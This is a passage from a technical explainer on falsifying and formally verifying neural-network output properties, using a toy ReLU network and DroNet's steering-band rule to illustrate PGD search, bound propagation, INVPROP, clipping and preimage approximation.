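The suffix preserves this meaning because ReLU outputs are never negative, so their sum V is zero only if each of them is zero. So V = 0 exactly when every inequality in the disjunct holds, which means the input breaks the original property. In that case the two scores tie at 0 and class 0 fails to win. For any other input, at least one term is positive and class 0 wins.

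Shriver and colleagues invert the prefix to show that it can produce every input in the box. For any such input x, the point (x − l)/(u − l) lies in the unit cube, and the prefix maps it to x. This formula divides by zero if an interval has no width, but then the coordinate has only one possible value, which the prefix always produces. If the permitted inputs form a polytope that is not a box, the prefix covers the smallest box around it and the suffix checks the remaining inequalities.

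The equivalence works in both directions. Passing a counterexample for either new network through the prefix gives a counterexample to the band property. Proving the band property requires a proof for both networks.

The proof also relies on the exact replacement of strict inequalities, so it holds for floating-point numbers but not for real numbers.

Score 1 can equal score 0 but never exceed it, because V cannot be negative. Software that picks the highest score often returns the first of two equal scores, so an attack program that checks for a change in the predicted class could reach a counterexample and not report it. For TensorFuzz, a tool that mutates inputs at random, Shriver and colleagues supplied a test that checks directly whether score 0 is less than or equal to score 1.

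### How projected gradient descent searches for a counterexample

Once V is the output of a network, finding a counterexample means driving V down to zero. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in small steps:

1. Choose a random image in the box.
2. Run the network and compute the gradient of V, which gives the effect on V of a small change in each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers V.
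4. Set any pixel that has gone below 0 or above 1 back to the nearest permitted value. This is the "projection".
5. Stop if V is zero. Otherwise return to step 2, and after a set number of steps start again from a new random image.

Shriver and colleagues restarted PGD until it found a counterexample or an hour had passed. They ran the other attacks only once per problem because, without a random start, those would repeat the same search. The published example for their program, DNNF, runs PGD on the lowest DroNet band and finds a counterexample after 0.69 seconds of searching, or 2.3 seconds including the conversion.

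Attack programs usually use a classification loss instead of V itself. With scores V and 0, the standard cross-entropy loss for class 0 is ln(1 + e^(−V)), so raising the loss lowers V. The slope of this loss shrinks rapidly as V grows. In typical 32-bit implementations, the computed probability of class 0 rounds to exactly 1 once V passes about 17, and the gradient becomes exactly zero. If V measures steering in degrees and the limit is 40, an image with straight steering has a V of at least 40, so the attack cannot move from that image.

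A search can miss many counterexamples that exist. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, compared search with verification on small image classifiers trained to obey logical rules. One rule required a network that sorts pictures of clothes to keep clothing apart from footwear under small changes to the image. For networks trained with a penalty that adds ReLUs, much like V, PGD found no counterexample for 99.8% of the test images. A verifier proved the rule for 31% of the images it checked, ran out of time on about 37%, and disproved the rule for the remaining third, roughly. PGD may look especially weak here because the networks had been trained against it. The 2026 verifier competition also included a benchmark, SoundnessBench, with counterexamples that its designers had made hard for PGD to find.

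### Units can change the direction of the search

In the table, a miss of 0.05 in probability counts for 0.05 and a miss of 6 degrees counts for 6. This difference in scale does not affect whether V is zero, but it strongly affects the route a search takes towards zero.

Consider an image with outputs (0.25, 4°), which needs a lower probability and a larger angle. Suppose slightly brightening one pixel raises the probability by 0.001 and the angle by 0.01 degrees. This adds 0.001 to V through the probability and subtracts 0.01 through the angle, so PGD brightens the pixel. If the angle in V is in radians, 0.01 degrees becomes about 0.00017, so brightening the pixel raises V and PGD darkens it instead. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the pixel changes by the full step in either case.

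The DroNet property file that comes with DNNF bounds z, the number before the sigmoid, and gives the steering limit in radians, so it uses neither of the table's scales. In those units, the pair (0.25, 12°) scores about 0.29 and (0.15, 4°) scores about 0.10. The miss in probability now counts nearly three times as much as the miss in angle, whereas in the table it counted 120 times less. Using z also removes the sigmoid from the gradient. This helps when p is close to 1, because the sigmoid is almost flat there and changes in the image barely affect p.

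In the file for the lowest band, the steering limit is 0.0873, which is 5 degrees in radians. But the flight controller converts an output of 1 to 90 degrees, so an output of 0.0873 becomes about 7.9 degrees. An image that results in a 6-degree command therefore breaks the rule as stated in words but is not a counterexample to the property in the file.

*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes a program that lets users write specifications for several verifiers. To address such gaps, the specification includes the conversion of units, which CAISAR then adds to the network file, much as the reduction adds its prefix. The user can therefore write limits in physical units. The paper also reports that two interfaces to one verifier, Marabou, gave opposite answers for one ACAS Xu property, and notes that CAISAR wrote its numbers in double precision while the networks used single precision.

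The imbalance in V is easy to reduce by rescaling the inequalities. Multiplying a row of A and its entry in b by the same positive number leaves the solutions of that inequality unchanged, so the equivalence proof still applies. Dividing the probability rows by 0.1 (the width of the band) and the steering row by 10 (the limit) changes the two scores to 0.5 and 0.6. These factors are only a reasonable guess, because they don't account for how strongly each output responds to the pixels. Flinkow and colleagues faced a similar problem in training, where they added a penalty for broken rules to the prediction loss. They set the penalty's weight from the sizes of the two gradients, so that both contributed in proportion. A falsifier could weight the rows of A the same way at every step.

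### A satisfied inequality gives no gradient

Rescaling cannot help with an inequality that already holds, because a ReLU is flat below zero. For an image with outputs (0.19, 4°), the probability is just inside the band, so the gradient comes entirely from the steering term. A step might raise the angle to 12° but also push the probability to 0.25. V falls from 6 to 0.05, and the gradient then comes entirely from the probability term. The next step might bring the probability back to 0.18 but reduce the angle to 9°, raising V to 1. A search can alternate like this for a long time, especially when the band is narrow and the steps are large.

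Researchers who train networks to obey rules have faced the same difficulty. In 2019 Fischer and colleagues published DL2, a system that translates logical formulas into losses. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) describes how DL2 translates x ≤ y into max(x − y, 0), "and" into a sum, and "or" into a product. Apart from how DL2 treats strict inequalities, this translation gives V for the disjunct "steering above 10".

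A single loss could cover both directions of steering by using the product (10 − s)·(10 + s) as the steering term between −10 and 10 degrees. This product equals 100 − s², which has zero slope at s = 0, so the search can't use it to choose a direction when an image produces straight steering. Using separate networks for the two disjuncts avoids this problem.

Taking the largest miss instead of the sum is another option, but then only the worst inequality has any influence on a step. Flinkow and colleagues use a smooth version of the maximum. For three inequalities with misses a₁, a₂ and a₃, which are negative where an inequality holds, it is

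(1/k) · ln(e^(k·a₁) + e^(k·a₂) + e^(k·a₃))

A larger k brings the result closer to the true maximum. Every inequality influences the result, even those that already hold. For the image at (0.19, 4°), with the rescaled rows and k = 1, the steering inequality has 58% of the weight, the upper edge of the band 29% and the lower edge 13%. The two edges act in opposite directions and the upper one has more weight, so their net effect on the search is to move the probability away from the upper edge while it is still inside the band.

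However, the smooth score is no longer a reliable test for a violation. The genuine counterexample (0.15, 12°) scores about 0.71, which is above zero. Flinkow and colleagues prove that their score agrees with the logic only in the limit as k goes to infinity. The smooth score could still guide the search, while the original sum is used to check whether the search has succeeded.

How much this would help on a band property is uncertain. The networks trained with the smooth score passed the verifier on the clothing rule for 87% of images, compared with 31% for those trained with DL2. But that experiment compared ways of training classifiers, and a loss that produces better networks may not be better at finding faults in a trained one.

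With the original sum, a search also tends to stop just past the limit, because nothing pushes it further once V reaches zero. A counterexample that close to the limit may disappear when another program runs the same network with slightly different rounding. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition tightened its rules for this reason. If an output meets the description of a counterexample only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. On DroNet's controller scale, that tolerance is about 0.009 degrees of steering. A falsifier can avoid the issue by searching for angles above 10.1 degrees instead of 10, but it may then miss a real violation between the two.

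### What the reduction covers

The reduction accepts any property whose permitted inputs and outputs form unions of polytopes, which means any combination of "and" and "or" over linear inequalities. Shriver and colleagues found that it could express seven of the eight types of property in the benchmarks then in use. The method fully supported 16 of 17 benchmarks, but the DNNF program fully supported only 13 because it accepts only boxes or unions of boxes as input regions. For example, the method can handle a limit on how much an image's brightness may change, which is a polytope, but DNNF cannot.

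The conversion also works for properties that involve several networks, once the user joins the networks into one. For verifiers better suited to checking a numerical limit than comparing classes, DNNV has a variant that requires V to stay above zero.

The reduction is less necessary for verifiers than it was in 2021, because the VNN-LIB files that they read in the annual competition can express a band property directly. Attacks still use it. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) trains a network to imitate a physical system, then applies DNNF to search for inputs that lead to a forbidden state. Shriver's newer tool, Agate, which entered the 2026 competition, uses a similar conversion that combines all the disjuncts in a single network. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) also generalizes attacks, treating the usual attack on a class as a special case of an attack on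 a logical rule.

The reduction does not cover nonlinear constraints, such as a cap on speed multiplied by steering angle, (1 − p)·s, which is not linear in p and s. A user can sometimes add the calculation to the network as an extra layer, so that the property only has to limit the result. A power-grid benchmark in the competition does this with sines, cosines and squares. Gradient search can handle such layers easily, but a verifier must be able to bound their outputs.

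The method also cannot directly express temporal properties, which concern a sequence of events. The one benchmark it could not express required an adaptive cruise control system to behave safely over time. Shriver and colleagues suggest unrolling, which means making one copy of the network for each time step and joining the copies. For DroNet this would work over a few frames, because the controller's formulas for speed and yaw are linear in the network's outputs. A rule that forbids a command to turn sharply at high speed after three images would then be a set of linear inequalities over three copies of the network.

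The images would also need a constraint, because otherwise the search could return a sequence in which a frame of random noise comes right after a frame of a street. Requiring that no pixel change by more than 0.1 between frames would take 80,000 linear inequalities for each pair of frames. This constraint would still allow sequences that no flight could produce, because what the camera sees next depends on how the drone has just moved.

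## How can a verifier prove the property?

Verifiers treat the proof of a band property as an optimisation problem. For the band from 0.1 to 0.2, they ask how large the steering angle can get among the images in the band:

maximise s(x) over x in B, subject to 0.1 ≤ p(x) ≤ 0.2

A second problem minimises s(x) under the same condition. If the band includes both endpoints, the property holds exactly when the maximum is at most 10 degrees and the minimum is at least −10 degrees. If no image has a predicted collision probability in the band, neither problem has a solution and the property is vacuously true.

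A verifier rarely needs the exact maximum angle. If it can show that the angle never exceeds 9 degrees in the band, the 10-degree limit holds. Verifiers therefore compute an upper bound on the maximum and tighten it only as far as necessary. An upper bound of 12 degrees would be inconclusive, because the true maximum could still be 8.

Falsifiers have already refuted DroNet's ten band properties over the whole input box, so the methods below are useful for smaller boxes, for retrained networks, and for finding which part of a band causes the violation.

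### A toy network

The following network is only an illustration, small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two outputs:

p = (x1 + x2) / 2

s = 60p − 10 + 10 · ReLU(x1 − x2)

The property is that whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.2, s is between −10 and 10 degrees. Over the whole square, s runs from −10 to 50. Where p is between 0.1 and 0.2, s runs only from −4 (for example at x1 = x2 = 0.1) to 6 (at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0), so the property is true. The difficulty for a verifier is the ReLU, which makes s bend along the diagonal of the square. Below, d is the ReLU's input, x1 − x2, and r is its output.

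### Encoding a ReLU exactly

Optimisation programs handle linear inequalities well, but a ReLU is not linear. A mixed-integer encoding gets round this by adding a variable δ that must be either 0 or 1. If d lies between a lower bound l below zero and an upper bound u above zero, four inequalities describe the ReLU:

- r ≥ 0
- r ≥ d
- r ≤ u · δ
- r ≤ d − l · (1 − δ)

When δ = 1, the last inequality becomes r ≤ d, so r must equal d. When δ = 0, the third becomes r ≤ 0, so r must be 0. These are the two branches of the ReLU. The toy network's other steps are already linear, and the band adds two inequalities, p ≥ 0.1 and p ≤ 0.2. A mixed-integer solver would return the exact maximum of 6. For DroNet, the condition would apply to z, the value before the sigmoid.

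A neuron needs a δ only if its input can be either negative or positive, in which case it is called unstable. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it always returns 0. Unstable neurons make the encoding hard to solve, because the δs of n such neurons can take up to 2ⁿ combinations of zeros and ones.

### The triangle relaxation and bound propagation

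One way to avoid the combinations is to let δ take any value from 0 to 1. Eliminating δ from the inequalities then leaves

r ≥ 0, r ≥ d and r ≤ u(d − l) / (u − l)

These three lines enclose a triangle around the bent graph of the ReLU. In the toy network, d runs from −1 to 1, so the upper line gives r ≤ 0.5d + 0.5. The triangle contains points that no input produces, such as d = 0 with r = 0.5. A maximum computed over the triangle can therefore be too high, but it is never too low, so a proof can rely on it. This method relaxes each ReLU separately, while *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* belongs to a line of work that relaxes several neurons together.

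With triangles in place of ReLUs, the task is a linear program, but general solvers are slow on programs as large as a neural network. Bound propagation is faster. It starts from the output and substitutes backwards until only the inputs remain. In the formula for s, the ReLU has a coefficient of +10, so replacing r with its upper line gives an upper bound on s:

s ≤ 60p − 10 + 10 · (0.5d + 0.5) = 35x1 + 25x2 − 5

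A linear function over a box is largest at a corner, and the sign of each coefficient shows which one. Here both coefficients are positive, so the bound is largest at x1 = x2 = 1, where it equals 55.

If the coefficient of r were negative, the verifier would substitute a lower line instead. Any line r ≥ αd with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and verifiers adjust α to get the tightest bound. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer. It also needs l and u for every unstable neuron, which it finds beforehand by bounding the earlier layers in the same way.

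A simpler method, interval arithmetic, carries only a range of numbers through each operation. For the toy network, it gives an upper bound of 60 by adding the maximum of 60p − 10, which is 50, to the maximum of 10r, which is 10. No input reaches both maxima, since p = 1 requires x1 = x2 and r = 1 requires x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Keeping the bounds as linear functions of the inputs preserves some of this connection between p and r.

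### Why ordinary bound propagation loses the condition

The bound of 55 holds over the whole square, but the property concerns only the band. Ordinary bound propagation computes a range for each output separately, here 0 to 1 for p and −10 to 55 for s. Together these ranges allow p = 0.15 with s = 50, even though no input produces that pair.

Tighter bounds on s alone would not help prove the upper limit, because the true maximum of s over the square is 50. In this example, a verifier can prove the lower limit without using the condition, since s never falls below −10 in the square.

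Branch and bound can account for the condition indirectly. The verifier computes bounds on the outputs over a region, discards the region if the bounds prove the property there, and otherwise splits it and repeats the process on each part. For a band property, it can discard a region if the bounds show that p stays outside the band or that s stays within the limit. In the toy network, the verifier proves the upper limit with 16 pieces by cutting the square into quarters, then quartering any piece that remains unproven. It discards three of the first four pieces immediately because p is at least 0.25 in each.

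Splitting every side of a box is impractical with 40,000 pixels, so verifiers for image networks usually split on neurons instead. One branch assumes d ≥ 0, where r = d, and the other assumes d ≤ 0, where r = 0, so neither requires a triangle relaxation. But the corner x1 = x2 = 1 belongs to both branches, so s still reaches 50 in each, and p still ranges from 0 to 1. Because the network has no other ReLU to split, a verifier that bounds the outputs separately could make no further progress, even though no relaxation error remains. The verifier has to impose the condition while it bounds s.

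### Carrying the condition backwards

A multiplier does this. For any input in the band, 0.2 − p is at least zero, so adding a non-negative multiple of it to s cannot make s smaller:

s ≤ s + λ · (0.2 − p), for every λ ≥ 0

The right-hand side can now be bounded over the whole square by ordinary bound propagation, and the result is still valid for s in the band. With the triangle relaxation, the right-hand side is at most

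(35 − λ/2) · x1 + (25 − λ/2) · x2 − 5 + 0.2λ

Outside the band, where p exceeds 0.2, the added term is negative and acts as a penalty. The choice of λ determines how strong the penalty is:

| Multiplier λ | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 | Upper bound on s in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 25 | 55 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| 70 | 0 | −10 | 9 |
| 100 | −15 | −25 | 15 |

The best multiplier is 70, which gives a bound of 9 and proves the upper limit. A multiplier of 60 on the lower edge of the band gives the exact minimum, −4.

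The multiplier also makes the proof easy to check. Every non-negative λ gives a valid bound, so a poor search for λ can make the bound loose but not wrong, apart from rounding errors. Anyone given λ = 70 can confirm the bound of 9 degrees with a little arithmetic. The multiplier also shows how sensitive the bound is to the band's edge. Raising the edge by 0.01 raises the bound by 0.7 degrees, so the same proof would work for a band that ended at 0.214.

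*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) introduces INVPROP, an algorithm that uses output constraints during bound propagation. Setting the multipliers on these constraints to zero recovers ordinary bound propagation. INVPROP searches for good multipliers and slopes α by gradient ascent and needs no linear programming solver.

### Tightening the neurons inside the network

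The bound of 9 is still above the true maximum of 6, because the triangle for the ReLU still assumes that d can be anything from −1 to 1. In the band, x1 + x2 is at most 0.4 and neither input can be negative. So d lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and the upper line of the triangle drops to r ≤ 0.5d + 0.2. Substituting this line gives

s ≤ 35x1 + 25x2 − 8

With the same multiplier of 70, the bound is now 6, the true maximum.

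INVPROP also uses multipliers to find such ranges. To bound d from above, it can add 2 · (0.2 − p) to d, which gives 0.4 − 2x2, and this is at most 0.4. The toy network needs one such step. In a deep network, a neuron's range depends on the triangles of the neurons between it and the output, and those triangles get tighter as their neurons' ranges shrink. INVPROP therefore works from the last hidden layer back to the inputs and repeats the pass while the bounds keep improving.

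A small example by Kotha and colleagues shows how much combining the two directions can help. A network takes one input x between −2 and 2 and returns ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1), and the output must lie between 1 and 1.02. Based on the input range alone, the input to the first ReLU can be anywhere from −2 to 2. Working back from the output alone shows only that it is at most 1.02. Using all the constraints together narrows the range to between 0 and 0.01, because a negative x would give an output below 1, and for any other x the output is 2x + 1.

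A verifier can also assume that the limit is broken and look for a contradiction. Suppose the toy network's limit were 8 degrees, so that the bound of 9 was too loose to prove the property. A counterexample would need 35x1 + 25x2 − 5 > 8 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0.4. These imply that x1 is above 0.3 and x2 is below 0.1, so d is positive and the ReLU outputs d unchanged. Then s = 40x1 + 20x2 − 10, which is at most 6 in the band. This contradicts the assumption that s exceeds 8, so no counterexample exists.

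A condition helps more when the two outputs are closely connected. In the toy network, s contains the term 60p, so a low p rules out most large angles. DroNet's training never paired its two outputs, so a low collision probability may exclude few of the inputs that produce sharp turns. In that case, the best multiplier would be close to zero and the bound would hardly tighten.

### How much INVPROP improved the bounds

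Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on controllers, image classifiers and a detector of unusual inputs. The first controller moves an object along a line, and the task was to enclose all the states from which the object would hit an obstacle up to ten steps later. An earlier method, ReBreach-LP, produced a region about 4,021 times the true size in 43 seconds. INVPROP produced one 1.46 times the true size in 18 seconds. Repeated tightening was essential. At ten steps, it shrank the ranges of the neurons by two orders of magnitude and the enclosing region by four.

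For a drone with six state variables, INVPROP computed a region 257 times smaller than the one ReBreach-LP computed after dividing the problem into 15,625 parts. INVPROP took 214 seconds, compared with 662 for ReBreach-LP.

One experiment compared INVPROP with the exact mixed-integer encoding on the detector of unusual inputs, which has two inputs and two hidden layers of 200 neurons. Each method had to enclose the inputs that the detector accepts as familiar. The exact encoding took 1,562 seconds and gave a region 1.47 times the true size. INVPROP took under 4 seconds but gave a region 4.39 times the true size. With the input square split into four, INVPROP took 12 seconds and the ratio fell to 1.14. This result was tighter than the exact encoding's because INVPROP could use a separate shape for each quarter, while the mixed-integer method had to cover an irregular set with a single convex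 shape.

The gains were smaller on classifiers. For four networks that read handwritten digits, adding INVPROP to α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on bound propagation, raised the number of proofs from 149 to 154 out of 200. An older tool that imposed output constraints through a linear programming solver proved 133, with average times of 13 minutes to two and a half hours per proof. On an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs, α,β-CROWN proved 48 of the 116 cases that remained after excluding the easy ones, and adding INVPROP proved six more.

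The classifier tests used small regions around known images, where the input limits already give useful bounds on the neurons. Over a whole input box, the initial bounds are almost useless, so the output condition can tighten them more, but they also need far more tightening. Computation also grows with the square of the network's depth if every layer is tightened, compared with linear growth for ordinary bound propagation. For the object detector, Kotha and colleagues therefore tightened only the last two hidden layers. None of their tests had a condition on one output and a limit on another, so the benefit for a band property on an image network remains to be measured.

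### Shrinking the region during the search

More recent verifiers use constraints throughout branch and bound. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) collects linear constraints that bound propagation has already produced. Some come from splitting a neuron and others from the output bounds. The output bounds often prove the property for part of a region, so the verifier only has to examine the rest.

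Their method applies these constraints in two ways. The first, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box. In the toy network, the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 0.4 reduces the square to one with sides of 0.4, which narrows d to the range from −0.4 to 0.4. The smaller box still contains the corner x1 = x2 = 0.4, which is outside the band, and the bound on s there is 16. The second, complete clipping, imposes the constraint itself while bounding each neuron, as the multiplier did, so it excludes that corner.

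For a single constraint, Zhou and colleagues prove that one can find the best multiplier exactly by checking only the values at which a coefficient reaches zero. In the toy network, these values are 50 and 70. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. In their comparison, one round of adjustments took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while a commercial solver, which they limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds.

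Tests on three benchmarks showed a trade-off between the number of subproblems and the time for each:

| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | Subproblems, relaxed | Subproblems, complete | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of controllers | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 98 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 150 s | 169 s |
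| Computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, but it was faster than relaxed clipping only for the controllers, where it removed 96% of the subproblems. On the computer-systems benchmark, it removed few more subproblems than relaxed clipping did and took more than twice as long.

A harder set of control tasks is closer to a conditional output property. Engineers show that a controller is stable by using a Lyapunov function, a number computed from the machine's state that should keep falling as the machine settles. The verifier had to prove that the function falls only for states in a large box where its value was below a given level, so the condition concerned a computed value. For a simulated drone flying in a vertical plane, the verifier without clipping failed to finish in three days. Relaxed clipping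 took about 58 hours and complete clipping about 22. For a larger region of states, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours. These results suggest that using the condition can determine whether a proof succeeds, but they come from a drone whose state is only a few numbers, far fewer than the 40,000 in DroNet's input.

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, carry the unsafe outputs back to the inputs by a different route. They describe each set as a zonotope, a centre plus several fixed directions, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. For the toy network, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5β1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5β2, so

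p = 0.5 + 0.25β1 + 0.25β2

Because the inputs and the output share the same factors, the condition p ≤ 0.2 becomes β1 + β2 ≤ −1.2. Neither factor can fall below −1, so neither can exceed −0.2, and both inputs are at most 0.4. In larger networks, each unstable ReLU adds a new factor for its approximation error. The verifier repeatedly shrinks the input set and recomputes the outputs until no unsafe output remains or it has to split the set. The method accepts any unsafe set in the form Ay ≤ b, so it can use the three inequalities for "steering above 10" unchanged.

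*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a solver that keeps a growing list of linear constraints, including some from the negated property, and uses them to decide which branch an unstable ReLU must take. The solver stores the multipliers that prove each new bound, so another program can check the proof without repeating the search.

### Measuring the share of a band that breaks the limit

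When a band property is false, a counterexample shows one input that violates it, but not how common such inputs are. Preimage approximation addresses this by describing whole regions of inputs. The preimage of a set of outputs is all the inputs that the network maps into that set, so the set S in the DroNet rule is the preimage of the collision probabilities up to 0.1.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses linear bounds on the network's outputs to build inner and outer polytope approximations of a preimage, the set of inputs whose outputs meet a requirement. The inner approximation contains inputs for which the lower bound meets the requirement, so they are guaranteed to be in the preimage. The outer approximation excludes only inputs for which even the upper bound fails it. PREMAP then refines the approximation by splitting the region with the largest estimated gap from the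 true preimage, on either an input or a neuron. Stopping early gives a looser but still valid approximation.

If the steering limit were 4 degrees, the toy network would violate the property. The band, where x1 + x2 lies between 0.2 and 0.4, has an area of 0.06. Since r is never less than d, inputs where 40x1 + 20x2 − 10 exceeds 4 certainly break the limit. In the band, they form a triangle with an area of 0.0025. The upper bound from the narrowed relaxation, 35x1 + 25x2 − 8, exceeds 4 on a larger triangle with an area of about 0.0057, and only inputs in this triangle can break the limit. So between 4.2% and 9.5% of the band breaks it. Splitting the ReLU into its two branches gives the exact share, 4.2%, all of it near x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.

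An engineer could use such a region to see whether the failures are concentrated near one edge of the band, whether a slightly different threshold would exclude them, and which inputs to inspect.

PREMAP is much faster than computing a preimage exactly. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, an exact method took 6,363 seconds on average and needed 131 polytopes. PREMAP took 11 seconds to find 15 polytopes wholly inside the preimage, covering 91% of it. Results against INVPROP were mixed. On a two-input parking task, INVPROP enclosed the preimage more tightly and faster. On a network that lands a simulated spacecraft, PREMAP covered three-quarters of the preimage from inside in 8 seconds, while an updated INVPROP needed 325 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining PREMAP's choice of splits with INVPROP's tighter bounds.

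Preimages remain difficult to approximate when the inputs are images. When Zhang and colleagues let a patch of 8 by 7 pixels in the corner of a handwritten digit take any values, PREMAP's inner approximation covered only 21% of the preimage before reaching the iteration limit. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) improved the choice of neurons to split and passed the consequences of each split back to earlier layers. They tested patches of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels on traffic signs, with a limit of ten minutes. For convolutional networks, the type DroNet belongs to, the share of inner approximations that reached 90% coverage rose from 36% to 70%. The rest of each image stayed fixed, whereas DroNet's properties let every pixel vary.

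The percentages also need care. Each polytope comes with a guarantee, but PREMAP estimates volumes by sampling random points, so a reported share is an estimate. Björklund and colleagues added confidence intervals, which were less than one percentage point wide in most of their tests with 2,000 samples. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute bounds that hold with certainty. They divide the inputs into boxes and add up the probability of the boxes that the verifier has settled. Their method also handles ratios, so it could bound

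P(p in the band and |s| > limit) / P(p in the band)

In one study of the ACAS Xu networks, the tool took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. But it works by splitting the input space, which suits networks with few inputs. In the traffic-sign tests, it completed only 13% of the inner approximations for convolutional networks.

The share of inputs that violate the property also depends on how likely each input is. If every image in DroNet's box counts equally, the share is determined almost entirely by images that look like static, so a violation rate of 1% or 50% is little evidence of how the network behaves in flight. Björklund and colleagues let users give some inputs more weight than others, but the estimates become unreliable when most of the weight falls on a tiny part of the box, as it would for street scenes.

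Researchers have also begun to use preimages to repair networks. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) adds an approximate search for unsafe regions to the training of networks that certify a controller's safety. The networks can then train on whole regions instead of the individual bad points that an attack such as PGD finds. For a band property, the same approach would retrain the network on the entire part of the band where it breaks the limit.

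## Why is a whole input box so hard to check?

Verifiers can often prove or disprove a property for a small box around one photograph, but usually not for the box of all possible images. Some of the difficulty arises with any ReLU network, however small the box. The rest comes from the width of each pixel's range, the number of pixels, the shape of the region that a condition selects, and rounding in computer arithmetic.

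### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking a ReLU network is NP-complete. Checking here means deciding whether a box contains an input whose outputs satisfy given linear inequalities, such as the three for "steering above 10". A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Kotha and colleagues cite Katz's result as their reason for accepting bounds instead of exact answers.

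One can show the hardness by turning logic puzzles into networks. The verifier competition has a benchmark of this kind, SAT ReLU, which Ladner and colleagues describe. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and a solution is a choice of true and false that satisfies every clause. To build the network, let each input x range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For each clause, let t be the sum of its three parts, counting x for "x" and 1 − x for "not x". Two outputs are then enough:

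y1 = 1 − (the sum of ReLU(1 − t) over all clauses)

y2 = the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, each unsatisfied clause lowers y1 by 1, so y1 equals 1 only if every clause is satisfied. Each term of y2 is the smaller of x and 1 − x, so y2 is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0.

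Such an input is a counterexample to the conditional output property that y1 must be less than 1 whenever y2 ≤ 0. In this case, all of the difficulty comes from the condition. Without it, setting every input to 0.5 would give a counterexample for any puzzle, because every t would equal 1.5 and y1 would equal 1. But a property without a condition can be just as hard to check. The single output y1 − y2 reaches 1 for exactly the same inputs, so proving that it stays below 1 also solves the puzzle.

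If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, the worst-case running time of a verifier that always answers correctly grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. For example, trying all combinations of ReLU branches can take exponential time.

The theorem concerns the hardest networks of each size, and it does not show that DroNet is one of them. Problems that are hard in theory can also be easy in practice at moderate sizes. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools in the 2025 competition solved all 100 SAT ReLU puzzles, each with up to 100 variables and so up to about 10³⁰ possible assignments. Another tool, PyRAT, found solutions to all 50 solvable puzzles but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsolvable. Proving that a puzzle has no solution may require ruling out an enormous number of cases.

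### Wide pixel ranges leave more ReLUs undecided

If a filter covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels with 25 weights, each 0.1 or −0.1, and every pixel can range from 0 to 1, its output can vary by 25 × 0.1 × 1 = 2.5. If each pixel can move only 2/255 up or down from its value in a photograph, as in the local DroNet properties, the output can vary by only 25 × 0.1 × 4/255, or about 0.04.

Suppose 13 of the weights are positive and 12 are negative. The filter's output then ranges from −1.2 to 1.3 over the whole box, so the ReLU at every position in the image is undecided. In the small box, a ReLU is undecided only where the filter's output for the photograph is within about 0.02 of zero. If those outputs were spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, about 4% of the ReLUs would be undecided, or 400 in a layer of 10,000.

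Each undecided ReLU also contributes a larger error in the wide box. At an input of zero, the upper line of the triangle relaxation is 0.62 above the true output, compared with 0.01 in the narrow box. Later layers add up these errors, which is why Kotha and colleagues describe bounds based only on the valid input domain as "almost vacuous". Better bounding cannot help in the first layer, because the filter's output really is −1.2 for some images and 1.3 for others. The verifier has to split the problem or use the output condition.

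The Relusplitter benchmark isolates the effect of undecided neurons. It uses networks rewritten to compute the same function with more of them. For example, if d always lies between 1 and 3, ReLU(d) is d, but it also equals 2 + ReLU(d − 2) − ReLU(2 − d), which contains two undecided ReLUs. The rewrite makes a property harder to verify without changing whether it is true. In 2025 the best tool left 22% of the Relusplitter problems unsolved, even though they were built from older benchmarks that included ACAS Xu.

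The difficulty of checking a box depends on how the network was trained as well as on the box's width. Ladner and colleagues report tests on classifiers for small colour pictures that had been trained to be easy to verify. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, the verifier α,β-CROWN exceeded its limit of 1,000 seconds per picture on 6.6% of the pictures. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, it ran out of time on only 1.3%, although the boxes were four times as wide. The second network was much less accurate (57% compared with 84%), and some of its checks may have finished early because counterexamples were easy to find. Even at 8/255, the box covers only about 6% of each pixel's full range.

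### Too many pixels to split, but not too many flight variables

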